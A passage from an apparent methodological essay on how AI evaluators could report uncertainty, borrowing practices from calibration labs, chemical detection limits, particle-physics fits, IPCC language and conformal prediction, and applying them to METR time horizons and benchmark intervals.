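
- a single value, if it is valid throughout the range
- a range, if the uncertainty at points in between follows from linear interpolation
- a formula
- a table, in which the uncertainty depends on the measured value and on other conditions
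- a graph that readers can read to at least two significant digits.

The stated uncertainty must have a coverage of about 95%. ILAC rejects open statements, such as "less than 2 parts per million" for everything from 1 to 100 ohms, because the list must be unambiguous about the smallest uncertainty a customer can expect. A laboratory also may not print a smaller uncertainty on a certificate than the one on its list. (A new organisation took over ILAC's work on 1 January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.)

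The British accreditation body publishes these lists. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for a laboratory in Norwich, run by the instrument maker Fluke, includes these uncertainties for electrical resistance:

| Resistance | Uncertainty, in parts per million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ohms | 3.4 |
| 100 ohms | 0.32 |
| 1 million ohms | 3.4 |
| 10 billion ohms | 87 |
| 10 trillion ohms | 9,000 |

The laboratory's relative uncertainty is about 28,000 times larger at 10 trillion ohms than at 100 ohms. For one type of voltage standard, the schedule has a table with a column for each voltage and a row for each frequency. At 100 volts, the uncertainty is 13 parts per million at 1 kilohertz and 31 parts per million at 100 kilohertz. The cells for 100 volts are blank from 200 kilohertz upward.

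A formula can replace a long table. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024) works through the calibration of a multimeter between zero and one volt. Some errors grow in proportion to the voltage V, and others, such as the rounding of the last digit on the display, are the same size everywhere. The two kinds are independent, so their squares add:

U = √( (11 × 10⁻⁶ × V)² + (2.9 microvolts)² ).

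This gives 6.2 microvolts at half a volt, or 12 parts per million of the reading, and 2.9 microvolts at a hundredth of a volt, or 290 parts per million.

The equivalent in AI evaluation is a table of intervals by domain and difficulty range, with blank cells for untested combinations. An uncertainty band around a fitted success curve corresponds to the formula. Under ILAC's rules, an evaluator with 495 short tasks and five long ones could not report one error bar for the whole set, because a single value must be valid throughout the range it covers.

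Evaluators could also publish an equivalent of the public list before testing any model, showing how wide the interval in each cell would be for a model that solves half the tasks in it. The Wilson interval would run from 44% to 56% in a cell with 300 tasks, and from 19% to 81% in a cell with six. A government agency choosing between test suites could then see which one is precise enough for its question.

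### Why a model is harder to calibrate than a voltmeter

The voltmeter's certificate refers to a unit. The Norwich laboratory compares the meter with a standard, which another laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to a national institute. Metrologists call this traceability. Each comparison adds uncertainty, and UKAS calls the part that comes from the reference "imported".

METR reports time horizons in minutes, a traceable unit, but a task's length in minutes isn't traceable, because it depends on whom METR hires and there is no reference standard for programmers. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error could shift the scale by a factor of 2.3. METR's intervals also treat the human times as exact, whereas a calibration laboratory would have to include the uncertainty in those times in its reported uncertainty. Evaluators could do the same even without a reference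 standard.

The other difficulty is stability. Instruments drift, so laboratories recalibrate them and use past calibrations to estimate how much they are likely to have changed since the last one. A downloaded AI model with fixed weights doesn't drift, so in that respect it is more stable than a resistor. But its score depends on more than its weights. Raising the limit on tool calls doubled DeepSeek-v3.2's score on programming puzzles, a larger change than a calibration laboratory would accept in a voltmeter. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt format, evaluation protocol and data contamination, which means that the model saw the test questions in training, as factors that affect scores. Developers also keep updating their models, so an ability estimate can be out of date by the time it is published.

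Test questions can also be faulty. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, have errors such as a wrong answer key or a grader that accepts "$7" but not "$7.00". On the revised set, DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 80.9% to 94.6%, which moves it from ninth to second among the 11 models they compared. Removing the faulty questions would have raised its score to at most 88.7%, even if the model had failed all of them. Regrading or some other change must account for the rest, so the example is better evidence that scoring matters than that those particular questions do.

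UKAS's guide tells laboratories to ask exactly what they are trying to measure before they evaluate any uncertainty. An evaluator can apply this advice by defining the object as one version of a model with a given prompt, tools and budget, tested on a given date. That combination is fairly stable, so an interval for it is meaningful. But readers usually want to know what the model could do for a skilled user with better tools, and an interval for one set-up doesn't cover that.

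The guide explains that when laboratories know of an important error in a test but can't evaluate it rigorously, ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to make a reasonable estimate and report the result in a way that doesn't give a false impression of the uncertainty. Contamination is this kind of error. An evaluator who suspects it can estimate a range for its effect, or at least avoid presenting an interval as complete when it leaves that effect out.

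### Limits of detection in chemistry

A chemist who looks for a pollutant in water gets a signal even from pure water, because instruments are noisy. The signal from a sample without the substance is called the blank. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities*, a set of recommendations from the international chemistry union IUPAC, writes the simplest relationship as

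y = B + Ax + e,

where y is the signal, B the blank, x the amount of the substance, A the sensitivity and e a random error. To estimate x, the chemist subtracts the blank and divides by A.

Suppose that the resulting estimates have a standard deviation σ when the substance is absent, and about the same when there is very little of it. Three limits follow:

1. To claim a detection wrongly only 5% of the time, the chemist claims one only if the estimate exceeds 1.645σ.
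2. A sample with exactly that amount would pass only half the time. For 95% of samples to pass, the true amount must be another 1.645σ higher, or 3.29σ. This is the limit of detection.
3. At 3.29σ the estimate is still rough, with a standard deviation of about 30% of its value. A common limit of quantification is 10σ, where the standard deviation is 10%.

Laboratories report a result as a plain number, an estimate or "not detected", depending on how it compares with two limits. Jackson Hole Airport's *Understanding Lab Results* (2023) gives an example from tests for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The laboratory's detection limit was 0.46 nanograms per litre and its reporting limit was 2.0. It reported 20 nanograms per litre of one chemical as a plain number, and marked 1.9 of another with a "J" to show that the figure was an estimate. It would have marked anything below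 0.46 "ND", for "not detected". Both limits can vary with the chemical, the sample and the date of the test.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a simpler rule in its national survey of drinking water. It sets a minimum reporting level (MRL) for each chemical, based on studies in several laboratories. Any lower result appears as "< MRL", according to EPA's *Fifth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule Data Finder*. EPA's *The Fifth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 5) Data Summary* (2025) shows that by October 2025, no water system had reported four of the survey's 29 PFAS at or above these levels, though the four may still be present in smaller amounts. Pace Labs' *Making Sense of UCMR 5 Results* gives reporting levels of 3 to 6 parts per trillion for three other PFAS that were found in roughly 18–20% of systems. Those percentages would probably be higher if the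 reporting levels were lower.

### "Not detected" for an AI model

AI evaluators can measure a blank, which on multiple-choice questions is the score from guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and a score of 33 or more only about 4% of the time. To reach 33 in 95% of tests, a model needs an expected score of about 41, which means answering about 21 questions correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest. The limit of detection is therefore 21% of questions answered without guessing. The limit of quantification would be about 61%, the point at which the estimate of that share has a standard deviation of 10% of its value. Evaluators would report a score of 30 as "not distinguishable from guessing" and a score of 45 as a number with a flag.

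For tasks that a model can't solve by guessing, the blank is close to zero and a single success counts as a detection. The limit of detection is then the lowest success rate that would produce at least one success 95% of the time, which is 39% with six tasks, 9.5% with 30 and 3% with 100. A safety team that saw no successes on six hacking tasks could write "below the limit of detection, 39%", which is more informative than "0%".

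Scoring errors raise the limit of detection. If the scoring program wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 tasks. The team would need four successes to claim a detection, and the limit would rise from 3% to about 7%. Human review of every apparent success, as METR does for suspicious runs, lowers the limit again. An evaluator can estimate the blank by running an agent that submits an empty or irrelevant answer to every task.

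AI developers could also borrow EPA's distinction between reporting levels, which depend only on what laboratories can measure, and health-based values, which the agency publishes separately for the chemicals that have them. If a model becomes dangerous at a success rate of 5%, a test with a detection limit of 39% can't show that the model is safe, however many times the result is "not detected". A team that compared the two numbers before the test would see that it needs more tasks.

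### No task of known difficulty

The chemist's limits depend on the sensitivity A, which chemists can check by dissolving a weighed amount of the pure substance in clean water and measuring the signal. Currie's recommendations include two kinds of control. Certified reference materials test the whole process, from preparing the sample to the final number. Standard test data, which are artificial signals with a known answer, test only the final calculation.

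AI evaluators can check their software on artificial results, as Jiang and colleagues did for item response theory, but nobody can prepare a task of known difficulty. An evaluator can write a puzzle with exactly 50 statements, as Kaiser and colleagues did for CogniLoad, but has to give it to models to find out how hard it is. That measures difficulty only relative to those models, and different tasks may be hard for the next one.

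Researchers have tried to predict a question's difficulty from its text. Truong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for reading comprehension questions in American school tests, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. They describe the approach as untested for more complex tasks, such as multi-step reasoning or interactive work. Those tasks are at the top of the difficulty range, where evaluators most want a standard.

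The analogy with chemistry also fails at the upper end of the scale. If a sample is too concentrated for the instrument, a chemist can dilute it tenfold and multiply the result by ten. An evaluator could restrict a model that solves every task, for example by limiting its time or tools, but wouldn't know how to convert the resulting score into a measure of the model's unrestricted capability.

"Below the limit of detection" makes sense for a success rate on a stated kind of task, which requires only counts and a blank, but much less sense for an ability. "This model's hacking ability is below the limit" suggests that hacking ability can be weighed out like a chemical.

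### Parton distributions

Protons consist of quarks and gluons, which physicists call partons. A parton distribution describes how many partons of each kind carry a given fraction, x, of the proton's momentum. Physicists fit these distributions to the results of many experiments and use them to predict collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

The experiments cover only part of the range of x. The NNPDF collaboration fits the distributions with neural networks, which can represent curves of almost any shape, and produces a large set of curves that agree with the data about equally well. The spread of these curves is the uncertainty. The curves nearly coincide where data are dense and spread apart where there are none. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021), which presents the collaboration's fourth generation of distributions, explains that the uncertainty would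 be infinite without any information, but continuity and smoothness limit it close to the data.

METR's bootstrap can't fan out like this, because it fits a logistic curve to every resample.

Other groups of physicists fit the same data with different methods, and the PDF4LHC working group combines three of the results with equal weight. This is model averaging, and it has the weakness described earlier for success curves, because the equal weights are a convention.

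### The future test

A band that widens outside the data may still be too narrow. Nobody can check this directly where there are no measurements, but physicists can pretend to have fewer measurements than they do. Cruz-Martinez, Forte and Nocera (2021), in *Future tests of parton distributions*, describe the procedure:

1. Take today's fitting method and give it only an old, limited data set.
2. Use the result to predict the newer measurements.
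3. Compare the gaps between prediction and measurement with the stated uncertainties.

The measure of the gaps is χ² per data point, which is roughly the average squared gap in units of the expected error. It is close to 1 when the gaps are about as large as the stated errors imply. Of the two old data sets, one stops before HERA, a collider in Hamburg that first measured the proton at very small x, and the other stops before the LHC.

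| Data used for the fit | Data predicted | χ² with measurement error only | χ² with the fit's uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before HERA | HERA and others before the LHC | 23.1 | 1.22 |
| Before HERA | LHC | 23.1 | 1.38 |
| Before the LHC | LHC | 3.30 | 1.30 |

The fit to the oldest data predicted the later measurements badly. A χ² of 23.1 means that the typical gap between prediction and measurement was almost five times the measurement error. But the method's uncertainty bands for those predictions were wide, and the gaps were about as large as the bands implied. The bands weren't far too wide, since that would have given χ² values well below 1 once the bands were included in the error.

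Evaluators need this property. An extrapolation to 100-hour tasks may be wrong by 20 percentage points, which is acceptable if the interval allowed for it.

The physicists acknowledge that the test has limits. The developers tuned the method on the full data set, so some knowledge of the later results may have leaked into it. HERA measured more activity at small x than most people expected. The modern method, given only the older data, followed the rise, but Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it at the time. They call a successful future test "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable extrapolation. *A data-based parametrization of parton distribution functions* (2021) adds that nobody has defined a strict pass mark.

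NNPDF's method passed its future tests, but other physicists still objected that its curves don't represent all the shapes that fit the data, which would make the bands too narrow. *Response to "Parton distributions need representative sampling"* (2022) defends the method partly by citing those tests.

### A future test for success curves

An evaluator can run the same test on a time-horizon curve by leaving the longest tasks out of the fit. Suppose a curve fitted to tasks under two hours predicts 60% success on tasks of eight to 16 hours, with a bootstrap standard error of five percentage points. The model then solves seven of 20 such tasks, or 35%, with a standard error of about 11 points. That result is 25 points below the prediction.

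The squared gap is 5.5 times its expected value when only measurement error is included, and still 4.5 times when the bootstrap error is added. For the ratio to fall to 1, the standard error of the prediction would have to be about 23 points instead of five. A single gap of this size could be chance, so the evaluator would repeat the comparison for many models. But all the models attempt the same long tasks, and an unusually hard set would affect every comparison, so ten models provide fewer than ten independent tests.

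METR's addition of long tasks in January 2026 was almost a natural future test. A future test would have used the old suite alone to predict success on the new long tasks before anyone ran them. METR instead compared horizons from the old and new suites, which share most of their tasks.

The comparison with physics fails at the next step, from a passed test to a reliable extrapolation. Physicists have theory that constrains the distributions even where there is no data. The momentum fractions of all the partons must add up to 1, so if the quarks carry about half of the momentum, the gluons must carry the other half, including any part at values of x that no experiment has reached. Established equations also describe how the distributions change with collision energy, so measurements at one energy constrain the distributions at another.

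Success rates don't have to sum to a fixed total, and even if we assume they never rise with task length, the range of possible rates at 100 hours is still wide. If a method predicts eight-hour results well from two-hour tasks, there is some reason to trust it when extrapolating from 30 hours to 100. But no law rules out a new kind of failure between those lengths, such as a model losing track of its own earlier decisions.

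The future test is therefore more useful to AI evaluators for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a curve's interval misses a result they already have, evaluators have little reason to trust it where the result is unknown.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one set of words for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is.

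The likelihood scale gives each term a fixed numerical meaning. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors choose a level based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees.

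The panel's 2021 report applies both to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The panel has high confidence in the 2°C end of the wider range but only medium confidence in the 5°C end. For sea level, the report gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. The panel has low confidence in projections of a rise approaching 2 metres, but it can't rule one out because nobody understands well enough how ice sheets might collapse.

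An evaluator could report METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, in the same way, with high confidence in the lower limit and low confidence in the upper one, which lies beyond the longest tasks. The interval alone doesn't show this difference in confidence.

### How readers misread the terms

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people sentences from IPCC reports containing terms such as "very likely" and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers varied widely and differed systematically from the official meanings, even when participants could look them up. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014 used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that people generally placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentences included the numbers next to the terms, the answers were closer to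 the official meanings, and people distinguished the terms better.

In AI evaluation, this kind of misreading would make the most important statements less clear. If an evaluator uses "very unlikely to complete the attack" for probabilities of at most 10% and "very likely to complete it" for at least 90%, many readers will take the first to mean something higher and the second to mean something lower. Evaluators who have a numerical estimate therefore have little reason to put it into words instead.

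The confidence scale is more useful because it can express things a percentage can't, such as whether the evidence comes from 300 tasks or from the tail of a fitted curve. But someone could easily read "low confidence that the model can do this" as "the model probably can't do this", when the evaluator only means that nobody has tested it. Stating the reason along with the label ("low confidence: no tasks over 30 hours") makes this misreading less likely.

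Climate scientists also have better grounds for high confidence than AI evaluators do. The estimate of climate sensitivity draws on the physics of clouds and other processes, temperature records since the 19th century, and evidence about ancient climates. These sources could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is strong evidence. In AI evaluation, analyses often agree because they use the same data. Nguyen and Fithian, Barry, Moss, and ErnestScribbler all analysed METR's results. If METR's task lengths are wrong, all four analyses share the error, so their agreement on a point would be one line of evidence with the statistics checked four times.

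AI evaluators also have less time than the IPCC. An IPCC assessment takes hundreds of authors several years and goes through several rounds of review, and the climate system is still the same when the report comes out. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An AI evaluator will usually have to assign confidence levels alone and within a few weeks, so the levels will be less consistent from one report to the next.

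### The reply that every science began this way

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) argues that other sciences faced similar crises and overcame them by building a theory of measurement. It distinguishes scores from measurements. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is only a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. On this view, AI evaluation has scores now and can have measurements later, and what it lacks is due more to the field's youth than to any inherent limit.

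The history of the other fields partly supports this. Currie's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data* describes "many years of conceptual and terminological disarray" over detection limits before IUPAC's 1995 recommendations. Two years after those recommendations, Mocak, Mitchell and Scollary wrote in IUPAC's own journal that the traditional ways of finding the limits were often unsatisfactory, and proposed a new one. Calibration laboratories, which look orderly now, agreed only in 1999 that accreditation bodies must have criteria for uncertainty. Until 2007, accreditation bodies and national institutes had different names for the same figure in a laboratory's list. Outside calibration, ILAC (2021) reports that people in many fields of testing still debate measurement uncertainty intensely, and that its evaluation hasn't matured equally everywhere.

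These fields reported uncertainty usefully long before they agreed on how to do it, so AI evaluators needn't wait for a finished theory. Some of what is missing is also easy to supply, such as a definition of what a benchmark measures, which takes an afternoon to write. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which about 22% lacked such a definition.

Chemists who disagreed about the definitions and formulas for detection limits could test each proposal on a sample containing a known amount of lead. AI evaluators also disagree about definitions, but they have no equivalent sample of known difficulty, and it is unclear whether difficulty is a single quantity. Truong and Koyejo adopt the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Temperature meets that condition,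 and thermometers made of different materials agree well once calibrated. Difficulty for AI models might not meet it, since the time humans take on a task predicts difficulty well in some domains and hardly at all in others.

Psychology is probably a better guide than physics or chemistry to what AI evaluation can expect. After more than a century of developing its methods, it has good statistical tools and agreed standards for reporting error, but researchers still have rival accounts of what a test score means and often can't use data to decide between them. If AI evaluation follows the same path, its reports will improve a great deal, but its scales will stay tied to particular tests.

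Unlike the four other fields, AI evaluation also affects what it will measure next, because developers use benchmark scores to decide how to train the next model. The properties of lead and protons don't change in response to chemists' tests or physicists' published results. A scale that is well calibrated for today's models can lose its meaning for later ones because developers optimised for it. Theory won't remove this problem, but new tasks that developers haven't seen can reduce it, and evaluators will have to keep paying for them.

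### Which practices survive

Several of the practices need no unit, no reference material and no law of nature, and these carry over best:

| Practice | What an AI evaluator needs for it | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate uncertainty for each part of the range, with blanks | A count of tasks and successes in each cell | Yes |
| Importing the uncertainty of the reference | An estimate of the error in task lengths | Yes, though the estimate is rough |
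| "Below the limit of detection" | A measured blank and enough tasks | For success rates, but not for abilities |
| Bands that widen outside the data | Several curve shapes that fit about equally well | Partly, since the width depends on the shapes chosen |
| Future tests | Results on long tasks to hold back | As a way to reject methods |
| Confidence levels for the evidence | Stated reasons for each level | Yes, with the reasons printed |
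| Likelihood words | Readers who know the official meanings | No, numbers are better |
| Traceability to a common unit | A task whose difficulty every laboratory agrees on | Not at present |

Leaving cells blank is the easiest of these practices to adopt and may well do the most good. A laboratory in Norwich can measure resistance to a third of a part per million, but it leaves cells empty where it has no accredited capability, and its customers don't think less of it. An AI developer that reports a "cybersecurity" score based on tasks of under four hours could likewise leave the cells for longer tasks empty.

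The future test requires more work from an evaluator, but METR and others who hold results for each task could run one on data they already have. For every model with enough results on long tasks, they could hide those results, refit the curve to the rest and count how often the interval contains the actual result. A low count would show that the published intervals for even longer tasks are too narrow, and roughly by how much.

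## Checking whether intervals hold in every region

The share of intervals that contain the actual result can be misleading when it combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and their 95% intervals always contain the actual result, while the other 10% are hard and their intervals contain it only half the time. Total coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, so the intervals look well calibrated overall even though they are unreliable for hard tasks.

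Most AI evaluation suites have far more easy tasks than hard ones, so intervals can hold at the stated rate overall while failing too often on hard tasks. To detect this, evaluators have to count how often the intervals hold in each difficulty band or domain separately.

### Average coverage and coverage within groups

Marginal coverage is how often intervals contain the true value across all cases, and conditional coverage is how often they do so for cases with a particular feature. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

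Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest computing coverage in each group and reporting the lowest figure. With small groups, the lowest figure will often look bad by chance. If ten bands have 20 cases each and true coverage is 95% in each, the chance that at least one band shows 85% or less is 54%. Evaluators should therefore print the count beside each figure, such as "17 of 20", which has a Wilson interval of 64% to 95%.

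### Building intervals from past errors

Most intervals in AI evaluation come from a formula or a bootstrap, and both depend on assumptions about the data. Conformal prediction uses the sizes of past errors instead. In its simplest version, an evaluator who wants 90% intervals does the following:

1. Fit the prediction method, such as a success curve, on part of the data.
2. Predict the remaining n cases and record the size of each error.
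3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 past errors, the rank is 90. If the new case is like the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument works even if the fitted curve is wrong. A bad curve makes large errors, which widen the intervals but don't reduce their coverage.

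In this version every interval has the same width. Evaluators can instead divide each past error by a rough estimate of how uncertain that prediction was, and multiply by the corresponding estimate for the new case. Harder cases then get wider intervals, though not necessarily wide enough.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used conformal intervals to predict missing benchmark scores. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, and its 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, they varied how many other AI models' scores on a benchmark the method was given. The median width of the 80% intervals fell from 32 points with five scores to 23 points with 20, while coverage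 stayed between 79.8% and 80.0% throughout.

This shows that the method works as intended, but average coverage close to 80% is almost guaranteed when the interval widths are set using errors from the same collection of scores. The average doesn't show whether the intervals hold equally often on the hardest benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves a similar question open. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the AI models' observed scores, but the few misses would matter much more if they all fell on one benchmark.

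### A guarantee for each band, but not for each point

Evaluators can also run the conformal procedure separately in each difficulty band, so that errors on hard tasks set the width of the intervals for those tasks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this Mondrian conformal prediction and gives a guarantee that coverage in every group is at least the stated level. In the opening example, the intervals would be wider for the hard cases and could be narrower for the easy ones.

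The drawback is that each band needs its own past errors. A 95% interval needs at least 19, because the rank 0.95 × (n + 1) can't be larger than n, the number of errors in the band. With fewer, the method returns an infinitely wide interval. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors, and an 80% interval needs at least four.

Even with 19 errors, the 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 19 that the evaluator might have drawn. Any particular set has a 14% chance of giving true coverage below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 past cases, which typically keeps the true coverage of 90% intervals between 88% and 92%. No AI evaluation has close to 1,000 past cases in its hardest band.

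Narrower bands would bring the guarantee closer to individual tasks, but only up to a limit. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem about features that vary continuously, such as exact task length. If a method guarantees its stated coverage at every value of such a feature, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value. This is because the data almost never include another task of exactly the same length, so without further assumptions, the results could jump suddenly at that length. For a success rate, the equivalent of an infinite interval is 0% to 100%. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limit for methods that make no assumptions about the distribution of the data.

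Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that contains at least 10% of cases. They proved that no method can do much better than using a 99.5% interval for every case. If errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% interval is 1.4 times as wide as a 95% interval.

Evaluators can avoid both results by choosing a few bands of task length in advance, or by assuming that success changes smoothly with length. The bands should match the decision. If a safety decision depends on 25-hour tasks, a band from 8 to 30 hours may show good coverage mostly because the intervals hold for the eight-hour tasks.

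### Tasks unlike the past ones

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the new case resembles the past ones. Evaluators can correct for a different mix of tasks by weighting the past errors. Suppose 10% of past cases were long tasks, but long tasks make up half of a customer's work. Each long-task error gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each short-task error gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the customer wants to know about 100-hour tasks and the suite has none, evaluators can't make this correction because there are no past errors to weight.

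Angelopoulos and Bates also give a coverage bound for when the distribution of cases has drifted. With equal weights and many past cases, coverage is at least about 95% minus twice the distance between the old and new distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.05, the bound is 85%. Tasks of up to 30 hours and tasks of 100 hours don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the bound is below zero, and the method gives no coverage guarantee.

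Methods fitted to past AI models can also fail on new ones that differ too much from them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that estimate an AI model's full benchmark score from a small selection of questions. When fitted to weaker AI models and tested on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. The methods had relied on patterns among the weaker models that did not hold for the strongest ones.

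Zeng and Papailiopoulos got a more encouraging result for 27 newly released AI models, using only data on earlier ones. Their method had a median error of 9.2 points when given one of a new model's scores, and 4.8 points when given five. These figures slightly understate the error because they count the scores the method was given as errors of zero. They also don't show how often the intervals held for the new models, which someone would need to know to decide whether to skip a test.

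### Scoring predictions of success and failure

Coverage alone isn't enough to judge a prediction method. An evaluator could reach 95% coverage by reporting 0–100% for 95% of cells and a wrong, very narrow interval for the rest. Coverage is also hard to check on single tasks because an evaluator can see whether the AI model succeeded but can't see its true chance of success.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is a common one. For N attempts with predicted probabilities p and outcomes y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

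Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better. If the true chance of success is π, the expected score for one attempt is

(p − π)² + π(1 − π).

The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is zero only when p equals π. If an AI model succeeds 70% of the time, a prediction of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a prediction of 90% has one of 0.25.

An average Brier score can hide a region where the curve predicts badly, too. In METR's January suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. If a curve is 20 percentage points too high on all of them, its expected Brier score over the whole suite rises by only 0.005. Evaluators can compute the score in each band, but they should only use it to compare curves within the same band, because a curve that predicts the success rate exactly still scores 0.25 where that rate is 50% and 0.05 where it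 is 5%.

### Two held-out comparisons on METR's data

Barry compared success curves for METR by leaving out one task family at a time, and the curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks in the same family can be so similar that results on one reveal the answer for another.

The shared slope scored best on both squared error and the log score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Barry also tried moving each AI model's slope part of the way toward the average. Predictions improved as the slopes moved closer to the average and were best when all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model seems to add more noise than information.

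Nguyen and Fithian took the shared-slope curve as their baseline and tested whether letting difficulty bend with human time improved on it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They used 12 metrics, which combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks:

- The scoring rules were the Brier score, the log score, and two scores that judge the 50% and 80% time horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8 and a success on a longer task costs 0.2.
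- The weightings counted every task equally, counted every family equally, or used a compromise between the two.

Both of their statistical models beat the baseline on all 12 metrics. The baseline beat METR's original curve on 11, which supports Barry's result. But all 12 metrics use the same attempts, so 12 wins are much weaker evidence than wins on 12 separate data sets.

Much of the gain came from AI models in the middle of the capability range, whose horizons lie on or near the flat stretch of the time-to-difficulty curve. For most individual AI models, the difference from the baseline could have been due to chance, and the curves for the strongest ones hardly changed. The new method therefore describes METR's data as a whole better, but gives little reason to prefer one curve over another for the newest AI models.

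Neither comparison tested predictions for tasks longer than those used to fit the curve. When an evaluator holds out a family with a ten-hour task, other ten-hour tasks usually remain in the data, so the curve only has to interpolate. Both comparisons also scored the predicted success rates, not the intervals around them, so neither shows how often METR's intervals hold.

### Predicting held-out benchmarks

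*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tested predictions across a much wider range of subjects. Its dataset, WILD, contains 65 AI models' answers to 109,564 questions, which come from 27 benchmarks and are divided into 163 sets. The researchers repeatedly fitted an item response model with several abilities to 55 of the AI models and tested it on the other ten. Once a new AI model had answered 16 well-chosen questions, the item response model predicted its scores on 112 other sets with an average error of less than seven points.

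Part of that error is unavoidable because each score came from 128 questions. For an AI model that gets about half of them right, chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

The researchers call this extrapolation because the new AI model had answered no questions from the 112 sets. But the 55 other AI models had answered them, so the method already had estimates of how hard they were. An evaluator with no legal tasks has no such estimates for law. The researchers also chose the held-out sets at random, not by difficulty, and reported the size of the errors without testing any intervals. The result is good evidence that a few answers can place a new AI model on an existing scale, but it provides little evidence about questions harder than any on that scale.

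### Hiding the hardest band

The direct way to test an extrapolation is to hide the hardest tasks and predict the results on them from the rest (a future test). None of the AI studies above both did this and counted how often the intervals contained the actual results.

The evaluator should choose the cutoff in advance so that the test extrapolates by the same factor as the real claim. Going from 30 hours to 100 is a factor of 3.3, so the evaluator would fit the curve to tasks of up to nine hours and hold out every AI model's results on tasks of nine to 30 hours.

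The interval for each predicted score must also include the chance variation in that score. Suppose the curve predicts 40% success on 31 hidden tasks, with a standard error of eight points. Chance variation in a score on 31 tasks has a standard error of about nine points, so the combined standard error is about 12 points and the 95% interval runs from 17% to 63%. Without the chance variation, the interval would run from 24% to 56%. Only about 81% of scores would fall in that narrower range even if the curve's standard error were exactly right, so an evaluator who used it would wrongly conclude that the method was overconfident.

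Repeating the test with lower cutoffs shows how often success on harder tasks departs from the trend on easier ones. Suppose an AI model solves 80% of two-minute tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length up to that point. A curve fitted only to tasks of up to two minutes would predict 46% success at 30 minutes. If the log-odds fall by only 0.04 per doubling between two and 30 minutes, as they might on the flat stretch, the true rate is 77%. An interval that missed the true rate by this much would be a warning about extrapolating beyond 30 hours.

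### How many trials are needed

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish intervals with 95% coverage from intervals with only 80%. In each trial, one interval either contains the hidden result or misses it. The evaluator chooses how many misses count as failure. This threshold should be low enough to detect intervals with 80% coverage, but high enough that those with 95% coverage fail less than 5% of the time.

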